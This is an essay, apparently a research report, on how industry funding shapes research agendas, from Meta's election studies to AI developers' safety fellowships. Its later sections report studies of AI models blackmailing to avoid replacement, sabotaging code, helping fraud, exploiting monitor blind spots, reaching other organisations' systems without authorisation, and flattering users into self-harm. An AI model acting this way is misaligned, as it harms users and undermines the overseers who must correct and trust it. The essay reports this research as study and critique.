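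Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. The order had an innocent reason, since such experiments are the quickest to analyse and appeal to leading journals, and the academics agreed to it. A more laborious paper on Facebook's whole information environment had to wait, although its lead author was an assistant professor who needed it for tenure. The early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for America's politics, and later papers got less attention, if only because they came later.

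That last effect is a form of agenda bias that would not show up in a list of the project's publications. The company would have benefited from the order in which the papers appeared, even if every planned paper was eventually published.

However, Columbia Journalism Review reported that Meta supplied virtually all the data the academics requested and did not try to influence the research. This is compatible with Wagner's account, because people tend to request data they believe exists and think they might get. Wagner proposed several conditions for real independence. Researchers should not depend wholly on the company for a study's funding, and they should have the raw data, be able to learn from insiders how the platform works, and guide the order of the work. The election study failed the first two conditions and partly met the others.

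### The 63 emergency measures

In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a criticism of the project that Wagner's interview had not covered. Their paper, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The paper on chronological feeds did not report these changes, even though they meant that its comparison group was using an unusual version of Facebook for part of the experiment.

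The public knows the details of only 12 of the 63 measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One measure reduced a post's visibility in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that it contained hate speech or incitement. Another pushed down posts with keywords about voter fraud, until Facebook withdrew it on 30 November, more than three weeks before the experiment ended.

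How much this matters depends on the finding. The paper reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. (The table shows the same difference as a 68.8% increase from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one.) Using separate data on news links, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% while the measures could have been in force.

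Untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the average algorithmic feed, and so about 4.4% of the chronological one. If the measures cut the algorithmic share by 24% and did not affect the chronological feed, the algorithmic share without them would have been roughly 2.6/0.76, or 3.4%. That is 22% below the chronological share, so the algorithmic feed would still have had a smaller share of untrustworthy sources, but the gap would have been about half as large.

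The true correction is probably smaller, since about six weeks of the experiment came before the election. Bagchi and colleagues also caution that they defined untrustworthy content differently from the original paper, and that a surge of false claims around the election may have affected their estimate. They attribute a "considerable portion" of the reported difference to the measures, which seems fair.

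The finding about attitudes is harder to correct. The experiment compared the chronological feed with Facebook's ordinary feed. If the measures made the ordinary feed milder than usual, the experiment could have missed some harm that feed does in other months, and the published figures can't be used to estimate that harm.

According to Jackson, the researchers stood by their process and results, and pointed out that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta did. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, report that the researchers acknowledged that changes to the ranking system during the study could have affected the results. They had also warned in the original paper that a different ranking system might give different answers, but readers had little chance of applying that warning properly because they did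 not know the system had changed.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a further paper from the project, found that average users saw relatively little content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and that reducing this content by about 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes. In July 2026, the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) raised the 63 measures again and objected to the study's definition, which counted a source as untrustworthy only if the detection system had caught it repeatedly. Whatever the system missed therefore counted as trustworthy. One estimate put the total impact of unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines at 46 times that of the posts fact-checkers caught.

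### From one study to a field

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor, Bergstrom and West made the election study part of a broader case in their 2025 paper on industry influence. They compare the 63 measures to air filters that a factory installs only while someone is measuring its pollution. The comparison is unfair in suggesting that Meta acted for the sake of the measurement. The company was responding to an election, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported on its emergency plans in October 2020. But the analogy is right about the design's weakness, which was that advance registration committed the researchers to a plan but left the company free to keep changing what they were studying without registering anything.

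Their main argument is that technology companies own both the product and nearly all the data about its effects. This lets a company bias research through the design of studies, even when the analysis is honest. Many experiments ask people to give up a platform, or one of its features, for a few weeks. If harm builds up over years, a short break may not undo it. Participants also still live among users, whose use of the platform can affect them.

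The standard of proof can matter as much as a study's design. In the election project's deactivation experiment, some users left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the vote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that leaving was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 1.5% of the time. After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the p-value rose to 0.076 and the result was no longer significant. Earlier company research on the benefits of Facebook had used looser standards, in one case accepting any p-value below 0.1.

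The correction was good practice, and the looser study dates from 2010, when such corrections were less common. Changing habits in social science could explain the difference, so Meta need not have planned it. But a reader who only counts significant results will still think the benefits are better established than the harms.

The same paper criticises a more recent project that Meta runs with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that campaigns for transparent research. In 2024, the center's *Request for Proposals for Research on Social Media and Youth Well-being* invited academics to use Instagram data to study teenagers and young adults. Meta would supply records of when and how much consenting participants used the app, for up to 30 days at a time, but not the text or images of posts, comments or messages.

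Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this exclusion leaves out the most plausible source of harm. Meta's own research had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. A study that measured only how many minutes each teenager spent on Instagram could not detect this difference, and might correctly find little connection between use and well-being.

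The Center defends the project by pointing to how it selects research. Meta has no part in choosing proposals. An editorial board of four academics, whom neither Meta nor the Center pays, assesses the proposals without knowing who wrote them. Eligible proposals that interest the board then go into a lottery. The Center also uses registered reports, in which reviewers accept a study before anyone has collected the data, so that an unwelcome result cannot prevent its publication. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Center says that Meta decides on data requests without seeing the researchers' names or hypotheses, and that the list of available data balances usefulness for research against users' privacy. Researchers may ask for items not on the list.

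These protections are much stronger than the election study's. The privacy concern is real, since a teenager's feed is full of other people's posts. Meta gave the Center a grant to run the project, but the board appears independent. If a research team's plan is accepted, its data request and Meta's answer normally become public too, so outsiders can see what the company refused. If the plan is rejected, both stay private unless the researchers release them.

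But all of this governs which proposals win, and the most important decision came earlier, when post content was excluded. The call for proposals also limited research to four areas. One is how Instagram compares with other influences on teenagers, such as gaming, school and family. Another is why Instagram use and poor well-being might appear to be linked. For example, people's existing beliefs about social media could affect the measurements. Both are reasonable subjects, but they also resemble industrial distraction.

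The eligibility rules could have a similar effect. Researchers must have no conflicts of interest, which may include ideological views or membership of a nonprofit if these might bias them. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude an academic who advises a child-safety charity.

### Medicine and food

Health researchers have studied industry funding for longer, and they have looked separately at whether it affects the questions researchers ask and the answers they reach. The best evidence on answers comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

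Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to show that the product worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had a favourable result, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their own results less often. Only four papers had the data needed to compare harmful side effects, and the estimate was compatible with a large difference in either direction.

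The usual quality checks did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation and on following up their patients, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that these checks miss an industry bias. Part of the gap could arise innocently, because a company has reason to pay for large trials mainly of products it already expects to work. But that would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less well.

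The following year, Alice Fabbri and colleagues published a scoping review, which maps existing research without combining it into a single estimate. They searched three databases for studies, in any field, of how industry sponsorship affects which questions researchers study, and found only 36. According to the University of Sydney's (2018) summary, 19 of these showed that industry tends to favour research on products and activities that companies can sell. Another seven used companies' internal documents and described deliberate strategies to reshape whole fields around topics that supported the companies' legal and political positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that sponsorship could influence their priorities.

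This review has no figure comparable to the Cochrane review's 1.27, because nobody knows what researchers would have studied without company money. Drug companies can be expected to fund drug trials rather than studies of diet, and the 19 comparisons of topics cannot show whether their money drew researchers away from diet or merely supported people who already worked on drugs. The internal documents are better evidence of intent, but they come only from companies whose papers became public, often because the companies were in trouble. It is reasonable to believe that sponsorship skews research agendas, but nobody can yet say by how much.

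Coca-Cola's support for exercise research illustrates both the effect of company funding and the difficulty of proving it. The earlier figures, which showed that food-industry projects dealt with inactivity far more often than with processed food, come from a separate study by Fabbri and two colleagues. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* names the companies as Coca-Cola and Mars, and quotes the study's conclusion that their funding appeared to "skew the evidence towards solutions favoring industry interests". *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, published by Cambridge University Press, acknowledges that it may be obvious that food companies sponsor research that suits them.

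It is less clear who chose the questions. Heiss and Freiling describe the International Life Science Institute, a research network that Coca-Cola and other food companies sponsored. Critics accused it of recommending exercise over changes in diet as a remedy for obesity. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite criticism that Coca-Cola's partnerships with exercise scientists let the company control which topics were studied. This is good evidence that the company decided what to pay for, but it does not establish that anyone at Coca-Cola wrote a hypothesis for a scientist to test. The company had no need to, because plenty of scientists already wanted to study exercise.

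Heiss and Freiling cite a comparison of studies on whether sugary drinks contribute to excess weight and diabetes. Most industry-sponsored studies found no effect, while nearly all the independent ones found a link. The public knows about this disagreement because anyone can buy a soft drink and study its effects without Coca-Cola's help.

### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers have some of the same control over what is being studied. Researchers can test a public model through an API without the developer's permission, much as they can test a drink, although the terms of use set limits. An internal monitoring system is more like Facebook's feed in 2020, because the host knows which records exist, decides which ones to share, and can change the system during the study. The postdoc who wants to attack a developer's monitor could spend months on one kind of log without hearing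 that a better one existed. She could also measure a monitor without knowing that engineers had tightened it the week before. A dated list of changes, which readers of the election study never got, would largely solve the second problem and take the host little effort.

Career rewards probably matter more in AI than they did at Meta. The election team included senior professors who took no pay from the company and had their own press officers, yet they still accepted the company's advice on which papers to finish first. A fellow who gets her stipend, her mentor and perhaps her next job from the host would find such advice much harder to refuse. How researchers weigh such rewards is largely unknown. *The ‘snowball effect’*, which examines what followed when academics took alcohol-industry money early in their careers, notes that little research has looked at how people decide whether to seek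 industry funding.

Unlike Coca-Cola and the other food and tobacco companies, AI developers have a reason to welcome critical research, since they may badly need to know what is wrong with their products. A soft drink company that learns its main product causes diabetes has no remedy that would preserve its profits, but a developer that learns its agents can sabotage its own systems may be able to fix the fault before it causes a disaster or a customer finds it.

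But a company may want to know about its product's harms without wanting others to know. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that asbestos companies were among the first to notice what the material did to people's lungs, and that Exxon's scientists made accurate predictions of global warming from the late 1970s. Meta's staff studied Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health, and the public learned of the research through a leak. All of these companies kept their results private. A developer's need for bad news therefore gives us more reason to expect it to approve a critical project than to release the findings. The need is also weaker when the harm falls on someone else. An agent that sabotages its developer harms the developer, but a company whose chatbot makes lonely users lonelier is in much the same position as Meta.

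## Whether AI safety research leans toward questions that suit developers

If developers mainly want bad news about harms to themselves, they are likely to support less research on harms to the public. Several groups have counted AI safety papers by topic, and their counts only partly fit this prediction.

### What would count as evidence

The best test is to compare the projects a host supports with those an independent funder would support, given the same researchers and access. Counting topics is not enough, because nobody knows what share of the research each topic should get. The same problem arises with the food industry's studies of exercise.

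Accounting for researchers' expertise can change the answer. Suppose 5% of computer scientists and 30% of social scientists would choose to study how chatbots affect mental health. A host whose researchers are 90% computer scientists and 10% social scientists would then devote 7.5% of its projects to the topic, while a charity that supports equal numbers of each would devote 17.5%. This gap would arise even if neither organization rejected proposals because of their topic, and it disappears if you compare only the computer scientists in each group.

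Comparing proposals from people with similar expertise is the right way to find out whether a host's mentors treat proposals fairly, but it is less helpful for finding out whether the whole field is skewed. The host chose to recruit nine computer scientists for every social scientist, and adjusting for expertise hides the effect of that choice. University researchers publish little about developers' internal monitors because they don't have access to them, so their papers are a poor guide to what they would study if they did.

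Topic labels are also coarse. A paper on monitoring might show that a company's monitor fails, that it works, or that a new one is cheaper to run. The postdoc's study would be in the same category as all of these.

### Company and university papers compared

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) come closest to the right comparison in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. They divided credit for joint papers by each institution's share of the authors.

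Safety research made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). But the companies' most influential safety work was on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and testing, mostly of models before release. Universities had far more influence in research on ethics and bias, including unjustified differences in how models treat people of different races or incomes.

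Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for keywords about eight kinds of risk that arise once people use AI products. By their count, matching papers made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The table breaks down their figures, with percentages calculated from each group's total (1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers).

| Risk area | University papers | Company papers |
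|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
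| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. Without those two rows, the share is 3.5% for the companies and 3.2% for the universities. Expertise probably explains much of the difference in medicine, since several of these universities have medical schools.

Misinformation is harder to explain that way. The companies published eight papers on it, but would have published about 23 at the universities' rate. They published 24 papers on accuracy, compared with 12 at the universities' rate. This roughly fits the prediction, because a developer loses customers when its model gives false answers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. However, eight papers is a small sample, and using a language model to build a better spam filter would count as research on misinformation.

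Persuasion and copyright do not fit the prediction. Both are legally sensitive for developers, yet the companies and the universities devoted about the same small share of their papers to them. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them. Pressure from companies can explain why university researchers ignored these subjects only if that pressure also affects research at universities.

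AI safety research may well lean toward questions that suit developers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* cites an earlier study in which 59% of papers on ethics and society in leading AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. If such ties are similarly common at the six universities, the universities are not an independent baseline, and the comparison understates any skew.

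Several features of the data make the 4% and 6% hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues classify only 26% of the papers in the medical row and 18% of those in the financial row as safety research. The sample leaves out system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, where companies often discuss risks such as persuasion. It also leaves out work the companies did not publish. Public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and Strauss and colleagues mention competition as a possible reason.

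They also write that companies "severely neglect" the risks of products in use, and argue that commercial incentives are the cause. In a footnote, they report that only about 15% to 35% of papers on testing dealt substantively with problems after release, which supports the claim of neglect. But the proportions were apparently similar at companies and universities, which suggests that the neglect is general and weakens the argument about commercial incentives.

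A small skew in company research could still matter a great deal because other researchers cite it so often. The five companies wrote 30% of the papers credited to the two groups and received 60% of the citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found a similar pattern in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of papers with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also cited each other slightly more than expected.

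That study covers AI as a whole and does not sort papers by safety topic, so it cannot show which safety questions benefited. It counts only funding that authors acknowledged, and its data end in 2022, before Anthropic or OpenAI began their safety fellowships. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* does not provide a second measurement, since its evidence that companies concentrate on work before release is the paper by Strauss and colleagues.

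### How companies' safety topics have changed

An older count shows how quickly the topics can change. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, and only one was about model organisms. None was about AI control or the risks that arise when AI systems interact.

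The largest category also has the clearest commercial value, since training on human feedback makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer. But without an outside group for comparison, the figures can't show that the companies favoured it for that reason. The count also covers only research on developing safe models, so a company that ignored the harms of its existing products would look the same as one that studied them closely. Counts like this also depend heavily on the search. The first version left out relevant papers because of a coding error, which was corrected in September 2024.

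Delaney and colleagues also tried to predict what companies would study next by considering whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. They concluded that without outside support, progress might be slow on model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and models that are safe by design.

The prediction about model organisms was wrong at Anthropic, which now offers them as a research area for its fellows. Its *Alignment Science Blog*, which includes work by staff and fellows, lists 34 pieces of research from August 2025 to July 2026. By a rough count of their summaries, at least five use models that researchers trained to misbehave, and at least two are explicitly about AI control. The other two predictions have held up better, since only one post studies teams of AI agents and none is obviously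 about safety by design.

These numbers show that commercial incentives, at least as outsiders judged them in 2024, poorly predicted what a developer would support. Delaney and colleagues had left out the values of companies' leaders and staff because they could not tell how those values would affect research priorities. The numbers do not measure a trend across the industry, because one team's blog is not comparable with three companies' papers.

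### A list that no single developer wrote

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) offers another comparison, with priorities from a broader group. It sets out topics from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including academics, officials and nonprofit staff.

The contributors also include developers' employees, with two from Anthropic, one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and others from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. One of the 14 steering committee members is from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded. The three lead writers work at Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI. Everyone took part in a personal capacity.

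Developers therefore contributed to the list but were far from a majority. They could still have had disproportionate influence, because the writers revised the text after several rounds of comments and aimed for broad agreement, so they might have dropped a topic that a few participants strongly opposed. But the final list includes several topics that developers might find uncomfortable, such as independent access for outside testers and shared reporting of incidents.

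The table compares its main areas with the topics the two companies advertise to safety fellows. The matches are approximate because a broad heading can cover many topics.

| Area in the Singapore list | Anthropic's areas for safety fellows | OpenAI's priority areas |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI security | High-severity misuse |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Partly, under adversarial robustness | High-severity misuse |
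| Reliability and security of AI agents | AI control, AI security | Agentic oversight |
| Loss of control over AI | Scalable oversight, AI control, model organisms | Agentic oversight, safety evaluation |
| Models that anyone can download | No heading | No heading |
| Child safety and sexual imagery | No heading | Possibly high-severity misuse |
| Mental health and consumer protection | No heading | Possibly ethics or safety evaluation |
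| Safety practices inside companies | No heading | No heading |

Both companies' lists cover the most catastrophic risks well. Anthropic's list covers harms to ordinary users less thoroughly, and neither list includes how companies handle safety, which the Singapore list includes as a research problem. When a company discovers worrying behaviour in a model, it might escalate the problem quickly or play it down to focus on other things. Audits of how organisations respond are still uncommon.

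You would expect these gaps if hosts avoided inconvenient topics, but not the gap on downloadable models. Anthropic and OpenAI make most of their money from models that customers can't download, so research on the dangers of free downloadable ones could help them commercially. Anthropic also offers model welfare as a research topic, although it is not one of the Singapore list's main areas. If models have interests that deserve protection, developers would bear much of the burden of protecting them.

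The hosts also support work outside the headings. According to USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school that advertised the programme to its students, Anthropic had five tracks for fellows starting in January 2027. The economics and policy track could include AI's effect on jobs, which the Singapore list treats as part of studying AI's impact. The other tracks were safety, security, machine-learning systems and performance, and reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results. Judging by their names, the last two have more to do with building models than with checking them.

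The Singapore list cannot show that a host spends too little on any topic, because it does not include how much money or effort each one deserves. It excludes policy research, so it resembles the companies' lists more than a list by lawyers or economists would. Casper and Mindermann also write that current research greatly under-emphasises AI's effects on society, but they attribute this to the difficulty of forecasting effects spread across a whole society rather than to the companies.

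Difficulty and lack of access do not fully explain why work on mental health is missing. Casper and Mindermann describe research on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. A fellow could do a study like that in four months with public data. It would also have been useful to a host, because in April 2025 OpenAI's own tests did not detect that a version of its GPT-4o model agreed with users so readily that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

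### Fellows' findings that embarrassed their host

Topic lists don't show what happens when a hosted project produces unfavorable results. The best-known case is the Anthropic fellows' study of 16 models in simulated companies, where each model could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. In one test, each model faced replacement and could threaten to expose an engineer's affair.

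Fortune (2025) reported how often five of the models resorted to blackmail:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

In another scenario, which the researchers made deliberately extreme, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

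Anthropic published a study in which its own model tied for the worst result of these five. The scenarios were designed to elicit blackmail, so the rates don't measure how often Claude would blackmail a real customer. But the study predictably led to bad headlines, so it can reasonably be called critical of Anthropic. A host determined to protect its image could have tested only its rivals or suggested another topic.

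The company also kept studying the subject afterwards. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used the same behaviour to examine how well safety training carries over to new situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four more failures in models from several developers, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. Lynch did this work as an Anthropic fellow, and one co-author works at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

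Fellows also discovered subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They had a teacher model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a student model on them. The student developed a preference for owls too. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers had rigorously filtered the data.

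This finding is awkward for developers, who often train new models on text written by older ones and want to rely on filters to keep that text safe. The effect occurs only when teacher and student start from the same base model, so it matters more for a developer's own successive models, including Anthropic's, than for copies a rival might make.

A third project, SLEIGHT-Bench, comes close to the postdoc's plan. Anthropic lists it among its fellows' publications. SLEIGHT-Bench collects records of AI agents behaving in ways that exploit blind spots in the monitors developers use to catch misconduct. The published description refers to monitoring systems in general, not to one company's monitor. Even so, Anthropic clearly allowed its fellows to study the weaknesses of monitors.

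### Do these findings concern the host itself?

A sceptic could reply that all of this research is about model behaviour or industry-wide problems, not the host's own decisions, security or business practices.

The blackmail study partly supports the sceptic's view. Anthropic had disclosed Claude's behaviour in the Claude Opus 4 system card before the larger study came out. Fortune said the research aimed to show that the problem was typical of leading models and not unique to Claude. Much of what the fellows added therefore reflected badly on Anthropic's competitors.

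Vivid results can also be useful to the host. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). A frightening result about every leading model supports Anthropic's long-standing claims that advanced AI is dangerous and that the company takes the danger unusually seriously.

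But the reply is weaker than it seems, because a study can benefit its host in one way and still be critical of it in another. Claude's behaviour is what Anthropic sells, and a customer deciding whether to let it handle email unsupervised has good reason to care about a blackmail rate of 96%. Testing rivals as well is better science, since results from one model alone would not show whether the cause was that company's training or something common to all the models. Policymakers who take such results seriously may also pass laws that cost Anthropic money.

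The sceptic has a stronger case about the company's own conduct. Of the 34 pieces of research on Anthropic's blog, about five, including SLEIGHT-Bench, test safeguards or written rules that developers rely on. Another of the five used more than 300,000 queries to test the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities. A third studied how an attacker might corrupt the data used to train a safety filter.

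The remaining two reached conclusions more comfortable for Anthropic. One found that the company's pre-release checks could catch a model that researchers had trained to sabotage it openly. The other rated the risk of sabotage from Anthropic's deployed models as very low, though not fully negligible. None of the 34 appears to examine Anthropic's commercial conduct, such as how it responds to user complaints. A blog by machine-learning researchers is unlikely to publish that kind of study, so its absence is weak evidence of avoidance. Such a study would fit better in the economics and policy track.

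Anthropic does publish bad news about its own security. In 2026 it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found three after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed some relevant transcripts. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR, and a further scan found the fourth incident, which dated from January.

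This answers the sceptic more directly than the blackmail study does, because it concerns a failure in how the company ran its tests. But the company was investigating itself after something had gone wrong. It also found the last incident while preparing to show its records to outsiders, which suggests that outside scrutiny can improve even an honest internal investigation. Fellows who use public models can't provide that kind of scrutiny.

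### Three explanations for the tilt

Critics of the developers usually emphasise convenience as the explanation. If they are right, hosted research should be scarcest where the results would hurt the host most. The shortage of company papers on misinformation and the absence of company safety practices from both topic lists fit this explanation, but the blackmail study, subliminal learning and the similar shares for persuasion and copyright do not. Strauss and colleagues point out that detailed records of how people use a product could expose its developer to lawsuits. This gives companies a strong reason to withhold data, and researchers without data may choose another topic.

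Developers could also be choosing the topics that matter most. The Singapore list supports this, because its many contributors, most of whom don't work for developers, also prioritized loss of control, cyberattacks and the oversight of agents. The incidents involving Claude make these look like practical problems rather than speculation.

Technical priority is a less convincing reason for leaving topics out. If every organisation did the research it was best placed to do, the companies would lead the study of harms to users, because they hold nearly all the records of how people use their products. University researchers have very few such records, yet they devote at least as large a share of their papers to these harms. Protecting users' privacy makes it harder to share the records, but a host could let a fellow analyse anonymised records on its premises.

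The third explanation is that researchers prefer some questions and methods to others. *Studying People to Study AI* reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them academics, and interviews with 17. The study covered research on human participants, which is often the only way to find out whether a chatbot makes people lonelier or changes their minds. Researchers with a technical background had a weaker preference for these methods than those who study technology's place in society. All the groups valued this research more than they practised it.

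Lack of time and money seems to be a large part of the reason. Respondents rated how much various obstacles had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while the effect on their careers averaged only 0.9. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. Some had academic supervisors who opposed research on people or did not see its value.

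A preference for quick technical work therefore exists in universities too, where no host approves the projects. The researchers didn't ask whether pressure from a company was an obstacle, so the survey can't rule out company influence. They also recruited mainly through one conference, and the people who agreed to an interview were probably more interested than most in human research. But the survey shows that a supervisor's preferences and a small budget can produce much the same gap without a company's involvement.

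Strauss and colleagues partly attribute the focus on models before release to a philosophy that stresses unlikely but catastrophic risks, and they cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as one of its sources. The book appeared before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so these companies can't have created this preference. Many of the people who founded and joined them already shared it.

This makes it hard to tell whether researchers choose a question because it suits the company or because they care about it. Someone who entered the field because she fears losing control of AI will readily choose a project on model organisms, and her mentor will probably approve. The company may be relieved that she did not ask how it handles vulnerable users, but it did not need to steer her away from that question.

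Researchers' preferences and real technical priorities probably explain most of the focus on catastrophic risks, since so many people outside the companies share that focus. Convenience to developers more plausibly explains the lack of hosted research on companies' own safety practices. The Singapore group considered that research important, and much of it needs little computing power, though it does need a company's cooperation. But the gap may also exist because mentors who train neural networks for a living don't know how to supervise an audit of their employer.

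## Existing bodies that choose researchers independently of the company

A selector who doesn't work for the company can back a project that no mentor there would want to supervise. Outside bodies already choose researchers in fields from air pollution to drug trials, but how much control the companies keep varies. Useful questions for comparing these bodies are who appoints the selectors, who pays, who writes the call for proposals, what the company can refuse, and how the arrangement has worked in practice.

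### Two ways of spending tobacco money

In 1988 the tobacco companies Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which used both independent and in-house selection. Scientists peer-reviewed most of its projects. The Center's board of tobacco executives chose a smaller group, known as special-reviewed projects. Barnes and Bero (1996) compared the two groups in *Industry-Funded Research and Conflict of Interest*.

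From 1989 to 1993, the Center awarded about $11.2 million to peer-reviewed projects and $4.0 million to special-reviewed ones, so the executives directly controlled roughly a quarter of the money. The special-reviewed projects were more likely to deal with secondhand smoke, to support the industry's position on it, and to go to researchers who already had ties to the industry. Barnes and Bero suspected that the companies wanted findings to use in court and before legislators.

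The same companies paid for both groups, so industry money alone can't explain the difference. But nobody put the same proposals through both kinds of review. The executives may have reserved special review for studies they already wanted, and some of those might have passed peer review too. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the companies used their discretion for their own purposes, but it can't show how many of the executives' projects an independent panel would have turned down.

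The companies also influenced the peer-reviewed projects. Most of these projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Barnes and Bero suggested that this work gave the industry credibility and drew attention away from smoke, which would make it a case of industrial distraction. Even if reviewers had judged every proposal fairly, this would not have changed, because the companies had already decided that the Center would study indoor air in general.

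### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) studies the health effects of air pollution with money from a regulator and the industry it regulates. From 1977, US law required vehicle companies to test how their emissions affected health. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on poor terms, which led to what HEI calls "dueling, defensive science". In 1980, the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives launched HEI to produce research that both sides could trust.

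The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members of HEI's board, who cannot be affiliated with any sponsor. The board then appoints the scientists who select the research, and the sponsors have no say in those appointments. A separate committee reviews the finished studies.

HEI typically receives balanced funding from the EPA and vehicle makers around the world. In 1986 the industry's share came from 24 manufacturers, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by the US Congress's auditors. With that many funders, no single carmaker could have closed the institute by withdrawing. HEI's newer energy programme has a similar mix of funding from the EPA, the oil and gas industry and private foundations.

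The sponsors have more influence over the topics. The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) explains that they often suggest research ideas and comment on draft calls for applications, but HEI's research committees make the final decision on priorities. Outside experts score the applications, and the committee picks from the top-ranked ones based on scientific merit, relevance to the call and fit with HEI's other projects. The board must approve the choices. The sponsors play no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies.

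A carmaker therefore can't refuse a study, but it can decline to renew its funding. Renewal comes up every five years, based on a research plan that the sponsors helped to shape. A committee that wants to keep both the industry and the EPA as sponsors has some reason to avoid subjects that either would find intolerable. However, the two want different things, so the EPA may want to keep a topic that the industry would like to drop.

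HEI also has safeguards that apply after researchers are selected. The review committee writes a commentary on each study's strengths and limitations. HEI publishes the commentary with all the results and releases the underlying data as far as participants' privacy allows. HEI takes no positions on policy, which probably makes it easier for a company to pay for research that may lead to stricter rules.

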